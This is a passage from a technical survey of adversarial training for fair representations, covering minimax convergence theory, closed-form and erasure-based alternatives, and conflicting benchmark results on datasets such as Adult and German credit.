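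*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a simple game with no saddle point, f(x, y) = sin(x + y), in which one player chooses x to minimise f and the other chooses y to maximise it. Whenever the sine is above −1, the minimising player can lower it by changing x. When it is −1, the maximising player can raise it by changing y. The result therefore depends on the order of play, and is 1 if the minimising player commits first and −1 if it moves second.

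The same thing happens in the fairness game with a task at λ = 0.5. The only candidate for a saddle point is θ = 0, φ = 4, where E = 0.153. If the discriminator stays at φ = 4, the encoder can lower E to 0.134 by moving to θ = 0.2. But the discriminator can then raise E to 0.163 by moving to φ = 5, which leaves the encoder worse off than before it moved.

Jin and colleagues call such a point a *local minimax point*. The maximising player cannot gain by a small move, and the minimising player cannot gain by a small move once the maximising player has made its best small response. At a local saddle point, the minimising player cannot gain even if the maximising player does not respond. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that local saddle points are a special type of local minimax point. The local minimax definition suits fairness well, because a data owner publishes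 the encoder first and attackers respond to it.

In the limit where the maximising player learns infinitely faster than the minimising player, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. One such case is θ = 0, φ = 4. Everyone has z = 0 there, so the discriminator's slope doesn't affect the loss, and training moves away from this point however fast the discriminator learns.

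Local minimax points may not exist either. Jin and colleagues construct a smooth objective on a bounded region that has none. If the players choose from closed, bounded sets, a *global* minimax point always exists, but both gradients may be nonzero there, and finding one is NP-hard in general.

### When a fast discriminator is enough

The main positive result concerns Φ(θ), the encoder's objective when the discriminator always gives its best response. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, prove that gradient descent-ascent finds a point where Φ is nearly flat, provided the discriminator takes much larger steps than the encoder. The objective must also be smooth, it must be concave in the discriminator's weights, and those weights must come from a bounded convex set. Because the encoder moves slowly, the discriminator faces a concave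 problem that changes only gradually, so it can stay close to its best response on average without reaching it in every round.

A logistic regression discriminator on Z satisfies the concavity condition with any encoder, because its cross-entropy is convex in its weights and enters E with a minus sign. A discriminator with a hidden layer generally does not satisfy it. Some fairness methods use discriminators simple enough to have their own convergence proofs.

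The theorem guarantees only slow convergence. The bound on the number of gradient computations needed to bring Φ's slope below ε grows as 1/ε⁶, or as 1/ε⁸ if the gradients come from random samples, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64 or 256. These factors fall to 4 and 16 if the objective is *strongly* concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. Weight decay ensures this for a logistic discriminator. The guarantee applies to the weights from a randomly chosen round, whereas people usually keep those from the last round.

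*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) later extended the proof to objectives with kinks, which ReLU networks produce. The extended proof allows the objective to have kinks shaped like |x| in the encoder's weights, but not like −|x|, and a ReLU network can produce both.

A flat point of Φ is not necessarily fair. Take the game with a task at λ = 2 and limit φ to values between −10 and 10, so that the theorem's conditions hold. Then

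Φ(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² − 2 log(1 + exp(−10|θ|))

Φ is lowest at θ = 0, where its value is −0.89, but it is also flat at θ ≈ 0.999, where its value is about 0 and the representation leaks completely. Starting from θ = 1, φ = 0, a discriminator that learns a hundred times as fast as the encoder soon predicts everyone's sex with near certainty, and the encoder ends at θ ≈ 0.999. When both learn at the same speed, the same game ends at the fair point. A faster discriminator gives the encoder more accurate information, but if it gets too far ahead, the encoder's gradient almost vanishes.

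Different learning speeds also don't help in the original game, which has no task. If the discriminator learns r times as fast, the quantity rθ² + φ² stays constant, so the circle becomes an ellipse and θ still swings between 1 and −1. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that separate speeds did not help in their example. They note that for any nonzero θ no best discriminator exists, because a steeper slope is always better.

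### Weaker conditions than concavity

Several theorists replace concavity with the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, which requires a player's gradient to be large wherever the player is far from its best response. The player then cannot get stuck at a point worse than its best response, even if the objective has a complicated shape. In ordinary minimisation, the condition is enough for gradient descent to converge quickly.

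In a game, the PL condition does not guarantee convergence, even when it holds for both players. In *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a smooth objective on a square, with one weight per player and a single saddle point in the middle. Training spirals into the saddle point if it starts nearby, but circles forever if it starts in a certain region further out, because the flow there preserves a sum of fourth powers (in rotated coordinates), much as the small fairness game preserves θ² + φ². A modified version circles even though the objective is strongly convex for the minimising player. The proof covers only infinitely small, equal steps for both players, though Mourrat expects the result to hold for finite steps too. Other researchers have shown that methods converge under the same conditions if the two players move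 at sufficiently different speeds.

The required difference in speed depends on the *condition number* κ, which is large when the objective is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) studies games in which only the maximising player satisfies the PL condition. In these games, the maximising player's steps must be larger than the minimising player's by a factor of order κ², which is of order 10,000 when κ = 100. With a much smaller factor, training can fail to reach a flat point of Φ even with exact gradients.

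A larger factor also increases the number of gradients needed, because the minimising player makes slow progress and the other player's large steps amplify the noise from random samples. Ha proves that no fixed ratio with non-increasing step sizes avoids this problem. Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that ties the minimising player to a slowly moving average of its past weights, needs fewer gradients by a factor of about κ without noise and κ² when noise dominates. Ha's lower bound does not cover optimizers such as Adam, which adapt their step sizes to the gradients.

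### How hard the general problem is

Without any such structure, it is hard in the worst case even to find a pair of weight settings at which neither player's gradient indicates a gain of more than a small ε within the allowed range. This is a modest goal, because every saddle point meets the condition and so do many worse points. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding such a pair is PPAD-hard, even if every weight ranges from 0 to 1.

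PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical example is finding where a route ends in a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. A route that starts at a junction with no street in must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is equally hard. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, which few experts expect, no method can find the pair for every objective in time polynomial in the number of weights and 1/ε.

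Earlier proofs of this kind let the allowed range of one player's weights depend on the other's. For example, *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) requires the two players to stay close together and uses only a quadratic polynomial as the objective. An encoder and a discriminator have separate weights with separate limits, so the 2026 result is the relevant one for adversarial training.

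Ordinary minimisation is much easier in this respect, since gradient descent finds a nearly flat point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Its loss is a *potential*, meaning a quantity that falls with every step until the gradient is small. Bernasconi and Castiglioni interpret their result as evidence that gradient descent-ascent has no potential, which fits its tendency to cycle.

With one weight per player, a computer can search a fine grid, and the hard part is reaching many decimal places. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deterministic method that can only query the objective and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach precision ε. A hundredfold gain in precision therefore takes at least about ten times as many queries. The paper also proves that the problem is hard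 for CLS, a complexity class inside PPAD, even when the method can inspect the formula for the objective. A fairness test needs only a few decimal places, so this result matters more to theorists than to data owners.

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found an obstacle that more computing power cannot remove. In their game each player has three weights, the objective is quadratic, and the set of solutions contains a closed loop. A continuous, deterministic learning rule that leaves every solution where it is cannot also draw all starting points stably towards the set of solutions, because it would in effect squash a solid block onto a loop without tearing it, which is impossible. The argument covers gradient descent-ascent with projection, momentum and most of the usual refinements. It does not cover randomised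 methods, or methods that converge to only some of the solutions.

We can infer little about any particular training run from these theorems. Each shows that there are objectives on which every method of a given kind fails, but the proofs construct those objectives deliberately, for example by encoding a logic circuit in them. Training two small networks on a census table may be a far easier problem. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one class of easier problems and mentions fair representation learning among the applications of minimax methods. A data owner also doesn't need to solve the game. One good encoder from one round is enough, if a fresh attacker cannot recover S from its output. Benchmark experiments do report unstable training, but the hardness proofs do not explain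 it.

### Steps that counteract the rotation

The other remedies change the steps instead of the objective. Close to the fair point, the loss in the small game is nearly 0.69 − θφ/2, and the difference between the methods is easy to compute. With η = 0.5:

| Method | Change in θ² + φ² |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | × 1.0625 per round |
| Alternating steps | no lasting change |
| Alternating steps with weight decay, γ = 0.1 | × 0.95 per round |
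| Extragradient steps | × 0.94 per round |
| Optimistic steps | × 0.93 per round |
| Step sizes that are sometimes negative | × 0.88 per two rounds |

In an *extragradient* step, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the point they reach, return to where they started, and take the real step with those gradients. From θ = 1, φ = 0, the trial step leads to θ = 1, φ = 0.25. The encoder's gradient is zero at the start, but at the trial point it pushes θ towards zero, and the real step leads to θ = 0.945, φ = 0.219. The drawback is that each round requires two gradient computations.

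An *optimistic* step avoids the second gradient computation by reusing the previous gradient. Each player updates with twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which is an estimate of its next gradient.

An unusual remedy keeps the original algorithm but makes some of the step sizes negative. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) starts from the reason ordinary step sizes fail. In the small game near the fair point, a round with step size α for the encoder and β for the discriminator multiplies the area of any region of starting points by 1 + αβ/4. If neither step size is ever negative, the area never shrinks, so the region cannot contract to a point.

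Their method works in pairs of rounds. In the first round, the encoder takes a normal step while the discriminator takes a step backwards, which makes its own predictions worse. In the second round, the roles are reversed. With steps of size h, the two rounds together give

new θ = (1 − h²/4) × θ  and  new φ = (1 − h²/4) × φ

The forward and backward moves cancel almost completely, and what remains points directly toward the fair point. Shugart and Altschuler prove that no schedule works on such a game unless its step sizes change over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. For curved objectives they use a randomised version, which they prove converges on all smooth convex-concave games at a speed comparable to that of extragradient steps, though the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

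One could also let the parameters circle and average them. In the small game, the average of θ over a full lap is exactly 0, which is the fair encoder. Averaging works here because z is proportional to θ. Shugart and Altschuler note that for deep networks, averaging the weights from different parts of a cycle usually gives a meaningless model.

Dong and colleagues avoid the rotation by turning the game into ordinary minimisation. They add a penalty that measures how much the discriminator could still gain by a limited move, then adjust both players' weights to lower the sum. Under their conditions, the method takes roughly 1/ε² steps to reach a point where both gradients are below ε.

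This goal is weak for fairness, because the discriminator's gradient can also vanish when the discriminator is poor. The conditions can also fail. They require that, near such points, the discriminator's gradient change noticeably when its weights do. In the small game, the gradient hardly depends on φ when θ is close to zero, so the condition fails at the fair encoder.

### Weights on a sphere

In Kim and colleagues' method, DRAF, the maximising player also chooses a subgroup weight vector v of length 1. Vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which is bounded but not convex, so Lin and colleagues' theorem does not apply even if the discriminator is simple enough to satisfy it. Their proof relies on the fact that moving two points to the nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Rescaling to length 1 can increase it. For example, the points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1)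 are 0.14 apart, but after rescaling they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. Group-robust training uses weights on the simplex, which is convex, so the distance property holds. Its objective is also linear in the weights and therefore concave.

The worst-case hardness remains, because an objective may ignore v, so games with v include every game without it. But Soleymani and colleagues' proof of an obstacle requires that the space of weights can be shrunk continuously to a point, which is impossible for a sphere. Their proof therefore neither establishes nor rules out the obstacle for DRAF.

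The sphere does not necessarily cause problems while the discriminator and predictor stay fixed. In the earlier example with balanced attributes and gaps of 0.3 and 0.4, DR² on the sphere equals 0.3v₁ + 0.4v₂. Its absolute value has two equally high peaks, at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and gradient ascent reaches one of them from almost any starting point.

Gradient steps turn v slowly when the predictor is nearly fair. If the gaps are 0.01 for women and 0 for people over 40, the best v is (1, 0). If a small update to the predictor swaps the two gaps, the best v becomes (0, 1), a quarter turn away. But the gradient that turns v is about as large as the gap. With a step size of 0.1, v turns by at most 0.001 radians per round, so the quarter turn takes more than 1,500 rounds unless the gap grows. At first, v gives almost no weight to the attribute on which the predictor is now unfair.

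## Discriminators simple enough to solve exactly or with a convergence proof

Descent-ascent cycles because each discriminator update responds to an encoder that is about to change. If the discriminator is simple enough, a formula gives its best response to any encoder and can replace it in the objective, leaving an ordinary minimisation over the encoder's weights. However, training then removes only the kinds of dependence on the sensitive attribute that the simple discriminator can detect.

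### Replacing the discriminator with a formula

Ridge regression predicts S with a weighted sum and penalises large weights. Suppose Z is a single number z, with z and s both averaging zero. The discriminator's only weight, w, minimises

average of (s − wz)² + γw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Cov(z, s) / (Var(z) + γ). Substituting this back gives the smallest possible loss:

J_s = Var(s) − Cov(z, s)² / (Var(z) + γ)

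The task classifier can be a ridge regression too, with a loss J_y of the same form. If λ runs from 0 to 1, the encoder minimises

(1 − λ)J_y − λJ_s = constant + [λ Cov(z, s)² − (1 − λ) Cov(z, y)²] / (Var(z) + γ)

Neither player's weight appears on the right-hand side. In the small fairness game, where z = θs, J_s equals γ / (θ² + γ). It rises as θ approaches zero from either side, so small encoder steps lead to the fair point without rotation. The encoder can still stall, because the slope is only 0.0002 at θ = 1 and γ = 0.0001.

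Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, apply this idea to a deep encoder. Their method, OptNet-ARL, uses kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships. Its smallest loss over n people is

J_s = (‖S‖² − ‖P_s S‖²) / n

where S lists everyone's centred attribute and P_s projects that list onto the predictions the discriminator can make from Z, allowing for the penalty. The encoder therefore minimises λ‖P_s S‖² − (1 − λ)‖P_y Y‖². The printed objective swaps λ and 1 − λ, which reverses the order of the trade-off curve but leaves the curve itself unchanged.

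Computing the projection takes time proportional to n³, so OptNet-ARL uses minibatches, and the solution is exact only for each batch. On artificial data, results hardly changed with batch size above 25. Sadeghi and colleagues also prove that no approximately trained pair of players can beat the exact solution on both accuracy and leakage. The theorem assumes that the encoder reaches its global optimum, which gradient descent on a deep network does not ensure.

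With linear players, the best number of coordinates for Z is the number of negative eigenvalues of λSᵀS − (1 − λ)YᵀY, which is at most one for a single yes-or-no task. One coordinate may be enough for that task, but it gives vendors with other tasks little information.

On the German credit data (1,000 people, with age as the sensitive attribute), a newly trained attacker predicted age correctly 80% of the time after OptNet-ARL, about the level of guessing. After descent-ascent, it was correct 87% of the time, the same as on the raw data. Task accuracy was about 77% for both methods. OptNet-ARL converged three to five times faster than descent-ascent, and the attacker's accuracy varied less between runs, but task accuracy varied more.

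The result on Adult is less informative. The attacker's accuracy was 67.4% in every run, which is the share of men in the data. Women make up about 15% of Adult's high earners and 38% of everyone else, so "man" is the best guess even for an attacker given a person's income class. A representation that consisted of the income label alone would therefore pass this test despite a parity gap of 20 points. Sadeghi and colleagues put the correlation between sex and income at 0.03, but these shares imply about 0.2.

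### Differentiating through a trained discriminator

Logistic regression has no such formula, but with a penalty on its weights it has a single best solution, W*. Ferber, Gupta and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, train the discriminator to completion in every round and then calculate how W* would change if Z changed. The gradient of the discriminator's objective is zero at W* and must also be zero at the new solution after a small change in Z, which gives a set of linear equations for the change in W*.

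With a penalty of 0.05φ² added to the discriminator's loss in the small game, the best slope at θ = 1 is φ = 1.63. Ordinary alternating training holds φ fixed while updating θ, so it treats the discriminator's cross-entropy as rising at a rate of 0.27 as θ falls. The true rate is 0.23, because the best slope gets steeper as θ shrinks.

The correction in this example comes entirely from the penalty, because without the penalty a small change in φ from the best slope would have no first-order effect on the cross-entropy. The correction matters more when the encoder optimizes a different objective from the discriminator's, such as Roy and Boddeti's entropy.

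Ferber and colleagues compared both targets with their alternating versions on four datasets. On the German data, among encoders that kept the attacker below 90% accuracy, the best task accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.0% with cross-entropy and from 70.7% to 73.3% with entropy. On Adult, at the strictest parity limit (a gap below 0.10), the entropy version reached 80.1%, against 81.5% for alternating training. These are the best test results over several fairness strengths and five random seeds, so luck may have influenced them. On COMPAS, the limits on the attacker's accuracy ranged from 98% to 100%, which is too lenient to test fairness well.

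### A sigmoid discriminator and what it guarantees

A vendor may use a more complex model than the discriminator. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* proposes a method, sIPM-LFR, with a guarantee that covers many such vendors, although its discriminator is only a sigmoid of a weighted sum of Z's coordinates. A very steep sigmoid acts as a cut-off, so the integral probability metric (IPM) for these discriminators is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people above a cut-off, over all cut-offs and all directions in Z. For the coordinate that is 0 for every man and −1 or +1 for women, the IPM is 0.5, whereas a linear discriminator detects no difference.

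The paper proves that this metric is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. For small nonzero values, the bound depends on the vendor's model:

- If the vendor's score is a very smooth function of Z, the groups' average scores differ by at most a constant times the IPM.
- If a network with one hidden layer can approximate the score well, the limit is a constant times the cube root of the IPM. Cutting this limit tenfold requires an IPM a thousand times smaller.

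The theorems do not give the constants, and they cover averages of the score and its powers, not approval rates after a hard cut-off. Suppose men are spread evenly over the odd numbers from 1 to 199 and women over the even numbers from 2 to 200. The IPM is only 0.01, but a classifier that separates odd from even numbers identifies everyone's sex.

The sigmoid is simple but not concave in its weights, and the paper does not prove that training converges. On Adult, sIPM-LFR gave similar results at different learning rates, while the results of Madras and colleagues' method changed considerably with the Adam optimizer. On the health-insurance data, encoders were trained without task labels and then used for five prediction tasks. At similar accuracy, sIPM-LFR had the smaller parity gap on all five, for example 0.055 against 0.103 on one and 0.138 against 0.170 on another.

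### Games over a finite set of decisions

A discriminator that receives only a yes-or-no decision, instead of a representation with endlessly many possible values, can be tiny and still detect every form of dependence between the decision and the sensitive attribute. This is because the decision takes only two values, so two numbers fully specify any function of it.

Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, penalise the *Rényi correlation*, the largest correlation between any function of the decision and any function of S. It is zero only when the two are independent. For discrete variables, it is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries

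P(decision, group) / √(P(decision) × P(group))

For the invented lender, the singular values are 1 and 0.22. With two groups and two decisions, the Rényi correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

In each round, the algorithm of Baharlouei and colleagues solves the inner maximisation problem exactly, then updates the predictor by one gradient step. They prove that it reaches a point where the gradient is zero to within a tolerance ε in on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. With two groups, this falls to 1/ε², the usual order for training without a fairness term. However, each round uses the entire dataset.

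Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, adapt the approach to minibatches. They penalise the chi-squared dependence

D = Σ P(decision, group)² / (P(decision) × P(group)) − 1

which is 0.049 for the lender, the square of the Rényi correlation. Applied directly to a minibatch of one person, this formula always gives zero, however unfair the model is. Larger batches also give biased estimates, because an average of ratios differs from the ratio of the averages. Their algorithm, FERMI, removes the ratio with the identity

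c² / p = largest value of (2cw − pw²) over all w

Here p is P(decision) and c is P(decision, group) / √P(group). For a fixed w, the right-hand side is linear in both averages, so gradients from minibatches are correct on average. The maximising player needs one weight for each pair of decision and group, so the lender example has four weights. For approved men, the best weight is 0.88, and the term equals 0.348.

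FERMI finds a nearly flat point in on the order of 1/ε⁵ gradient computations at any batch size. The proof requires a smooth model and a minimum average probability for every decision. Without that minimum, the bound grows to 1/ε⁸. On the Adult dataset with batches of one, three rival methods all failed to beat a baseline that replaces a random share of predictions with the majority answer. FERMI did almost as well with batches of four as with the full dataset, and hiding 90% of the gender entries made its results only slightly worse. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the framework to a family of measures that includes mutual information.

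Like Zhang and colleagues' method, these methods make only the model's own decisions fair and may leave information about S in Z. For a whole vector, there is no small table of weights to solve for. Neural Rényi, one of the methods compared in *Scalable Infomin Learning* (2023), approximates the two functions with neural networks, which brings back the original minimax game.

Even the decisions may be unfair in practice, because the proofs treat the model's output as the probability of approval. Suppose every man has an output of 0.6, while half of the women have 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 would approve all the men and only half of the women.

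### Training with few sensitive labels

Collecting everyone's sensitive attribute may be impractical or illegal. In *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2024) train an encoder on unlabelled photographs and use the sensitive attribute for only 5% of them. Their task loss is *contrastive*, meaning it is lower when the encoder gives similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. The discriminator is a small neural network.

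The loss compares each photograph with all the others and takes the logarithm of an average, so minibatches again give biased gradients. The SoFCLR algorithm reduces this bias by keeping a running average for each photograph. It takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to find a nearly flat point of the encoder's objective, even if the discriminator's objective is not concave.

The proof instead assumes that the discriminator's gradient always points towards the nearest best discriminator, with a strength at least proportional to the distance. The printed inequality has the wrong sign for a discriminator that maximises. Qi and colleagues cite a proof that very wide networks satisfy this condition. The condition fails in the small fairness game, which has no best discriminator unless θ is zero.

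On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained linear classifiers on the finished representations to predict the label "attractive". With SoFCLR, the parity gap between men and women was 36.5 points and accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 44.5 points and 80.5% for the same contrastive method without a discriminator. The encoder also transferred to another collection of faces, where the gap between age groups in gender predictions fell from 6.3 to 4.5 points. Tuning used more sensitive labels than training did, because the validation set was a tenth of CelebA and had the attribute for every image.

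### Erasing an attribute from finished representations

Linear erasure edits the vectors an encoder produces without changing the encoder. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) sets up a game in which one player removes k directions from the vectors and the other fits a linear model to predict S from what remains. If the linear model is a regression, the game has a closed-form solution, which removes the single direction given by the covariances between Z's coordinates and S. For classification there is no formula, and the set of allowed projections is not convex. The paper's method, R-LACE, therefore also allows weighted averages of projections, which makes the game convex for one player and concave for the other.

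*LEACE* (2023) uses a formula instead of adversarial training. It proves that, for any convex loss, no linear model can lower its expected loss by using Z to predict S if and only if all groups have the same average vector. This is equivalent to zero covariance between S and every coordinate of Z. The formula gives the smallest edit to Z that meets this condition. With two groups, it amounts to predicting S from Z by least squares, then regressing each coordinate of Z on that prediction and subtracting the part it explains.

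Suppose z₁ = s + e and z₂ = e, where s is −1 for men and +1 for women, and e is independent noise with variance 1. Ravfogel and colleagues' formula sets z₁ to zero, which makes an average squared change of 2. LEACE recovers s as z₁ − z₂, so it can be applied without knowing the person's sex. It then subtracts s from z₁, which makes an average squared change of only 1.

Equal averages are a weak form of fairness. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every man, and for women is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a lender that approves everyone above −0.5 would approve all the men and only a third of the women. The score also ranks a man above a woman two-thirds of the time. In discussing rankings, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise points out that a linear score can be informative about S even when the group averages are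 equal.

That paper also distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it within each value of the task label, as equalized odds would require. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women repay, and a coordinate is 1 for people who repay and 0 for everyone else. Lowering it by 0.1 for men and raising it by 0.1 for women gives both groups an average of 0.5. But among people who repay, men now have 0.9 and women 1.1.

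Nonlinear attackers are a bigger problem. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, applied several methods to GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and trained new classifiers to predict whether a word was male- or female-biased:

| Method | Accuracy of a linear attacker | Accuracy of a nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
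| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized Concept Erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the linear minimax game to nonlinear features of the vectors, but its protection did not extend to the nonlinear attacker. IGBP, Iskander and colleagues' own method, trains a neural network to predict the attribute, moves each vector to approximately the nearest point where the network is undecided, and repeats this with a new network. It has no guarantee against other attackers, and the nonlinear attacker still recovered a good deal of information about the attribute.

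The LEOPARD method, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), keeps only r dimensions of the representation, chosen so that the groups' distributions match as closely as possible in maximum mean discrepancy. Because this matching does not force the groups' averages to be equal, LEOPARD first applies a variant of LEACE. A smaller r removes more of the attribute but also more of the useful information.

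### Training without a discriminator

The strongest case that no game is needed comes from a bound on the mutual information. Among the non-adversarial methods that Qi and colleagues list is Moyer, Gao and colleagues' *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018). It uses a random encoder, together with a decoder that reconstructs X from both Z and S. Since Z depends on S only through X,

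I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) + (decoder's average log loss) − H(X|S)

The last term depends only on the data, so the encoder and decoder can minimise the first two together by ordinary gradient descent. The decoder already receives S as an input, so storing S in Z does not reduce the loss.

For example, let X consist of S and an independent fair coin B. If Z stores only B, then I(Z;X) is 0.69 nats, H(X|S) is also 0.69, and a good decoder has zero loss, so the bound is correctly zero. If the decoder ignores Z and guesses B, its loss is 0.69 and the bound rises to 0.69, even though Z contains no information about S. A poor decoder thus leads to an overestimate of the leak, rather than the underestimate that a poor discriminator gives.

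The usual objection to a fixed penalty is that it misses any dependence outside the form it measures. Baharlouei and colleagues tested logistic regression with penalties based on ordinary correlation and on a kernel measure called HSIC. When the sensitive attribute combined gender with race or marital status, strengthening these penalties reduced the parity gap only up to a point, while strengthening the Rényi penalty kept reducing it. The objection does not apply to the information bound, because mutual information is zero only under independence. The bound's weakness is that it can be loose, as Luo and colleagues found. Qi and colleagues add that methods based on variational autoencoders perform much worse than contrastive learning on complicated tasks.

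| Method | Class of discriminator | What the theory proves | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet-ARL (Sadeghi and colleagues) | Kernel ridge regression | Formula for the best response | Dependence that the kernel detects poorly |
| Implicit gradients (Ferber and colleagues) | Fully trained logistic regression | Exact gradient through the trained solution | Nonlinear attackers |
| sIPM-LFR | Sigmoid of a weighted sum | Limits on differences in average score for smooth models | Hard cut-offs and irregular classifiers |
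| Rényi penalty (Baharlouei and colleagues) | All functions of a discrete decision | Nearly flat point in order 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 1/ε² for two groups | Z itself, and cut-offs applied to scores |
| FERMI (Lowy and colleagues) | One weight per pair of decision and group | Nearly flat point in order 1/ε⁵ gradient computations, with any batch size | Z itself, and cut-offs applied to scores |
| SoFCLR (Qi and colleagues) | Small neural network | Nearly flat point in order 1/ε⁴ rounds, if the gradient condition holds | Whatever the small network misses |
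| R-LACE (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Linear model | Formula for regression, convex-concave game for classification | Nonlinear attackers |
| LEACE | Linear model | Equal group averages with the smallest edit | Nonlinear attackers, and linear scores with a cut-off |
| Information bound | None | Upper limit on I(Z;S) | Usefulness of Z, if the bound is loose |

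## What benchmark experiments show about fairness, accuracy and stability

Most people who use adversarial training pair an ordinary encoder with an ordinary neural discriminator. Few of the proofs apply to that combination, so the evidence for or against it comes mainly from benchmarks. In a typical benchmark, researchers randomly split a public dataset into training and test records, train models with several fairness methods and one with none, and repeat this with new splits or new random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the minibatches. The results conflict. On the same census data, adversarial training removed about three-quarters of the parity gap in one study and almost none in another.

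### Results from 2015 to 2018

Edwards and Storkey's method outscored Zemel and colleagues' prototypes at every weighting they tried. They also measured the parity gap on Adult as the weight on the fairness term grew relative to the weight on the task. The gap fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. Zhao and Gordon's later results level off in the same way. Edwards and Storkey also described training as unstable. They tried to keep the encoder and discriminator balanced by freezing the discriminator whenever its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder whenever that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

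Madras and colleagues tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. They trained an encoder on the insurance records of over 60,000 patients, using age (above or below 70) as the sensitive attribute. They then froze it and trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten other labels, each recording whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions. Averaged over the ten tasks, the equalized-odds distance was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for networks trained directly on the records. The adversarial representation was the fairest of five options on seven tasks, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the other transferred representations. (The paper's text puts the average reduction in unfairness at about 20%, but its table implies about 40%.)

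One of the five options followed Zhang and colleagues' design, in which the discriminator receives only the prediction and the true label. It was the fairest on one task, but its average distance was 0.25, hardly better than with no fairness training. Transfer is a hard test for this design because it aims only to make the original prediction fair. The table gives one value per task and method and doesn't show variation across random seeds.

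In experiments on Adult, Madras and colleagues trained seven models at each fairness strength, took the median result, and plotted only the best trade-offs. At small fairness gaps, each objective tended to do best on the fairness measure it was designed for. Results were less consistent elsewhere, which they attribute to unstable training. The median of seven runs can look good even if three of them fail, so a lender who trains only one model might get a failed one.

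### Opposite results on the same data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared several ways of making a neural network fair to men and women on Adult. Most are fixed penalties added to the task loss, including their own, which uses a kernel to compare the two groups' distributions of predictions. These are averages and standard deviations, in percentage points, with ten random splits of the data:

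| Fairness term | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Maximal correlation, estimated by a neural network | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 6.8 ± 3.8 |
| Discriminator | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

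Adding the discriminator lowered accuracy by four points and left the average parity gap unchanged. The gap's standard deviation over ten runs was 7.5 points, so the true average could be anywhere from about 11 to 22 points. Some runs were probably much fairer than the untreated network, and others much less fair. The choice of split explains little of this variation, since the gap varied by less than a point under the plain penalty.

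Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found nearly the opposite. Adversarial training cut the gap between men and women on Adult from 18.1 to 4.8 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Zhao and Gordon had a similar result at λ = 5. A discriminator can therefore succeed on this dataset, and the failure in Liu and colleagues' experiment must come from how they set up or trained their discriminator.

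Estimating the maximal correlation with a neural network also creates a minimax game, because the estimator is trained to find the functions with the highest correlation while the classifier is trained to lower it. In their table, this version reduced the gap to 3.8 points on the same data, which suggests that the minimax game was not in itself the problem.

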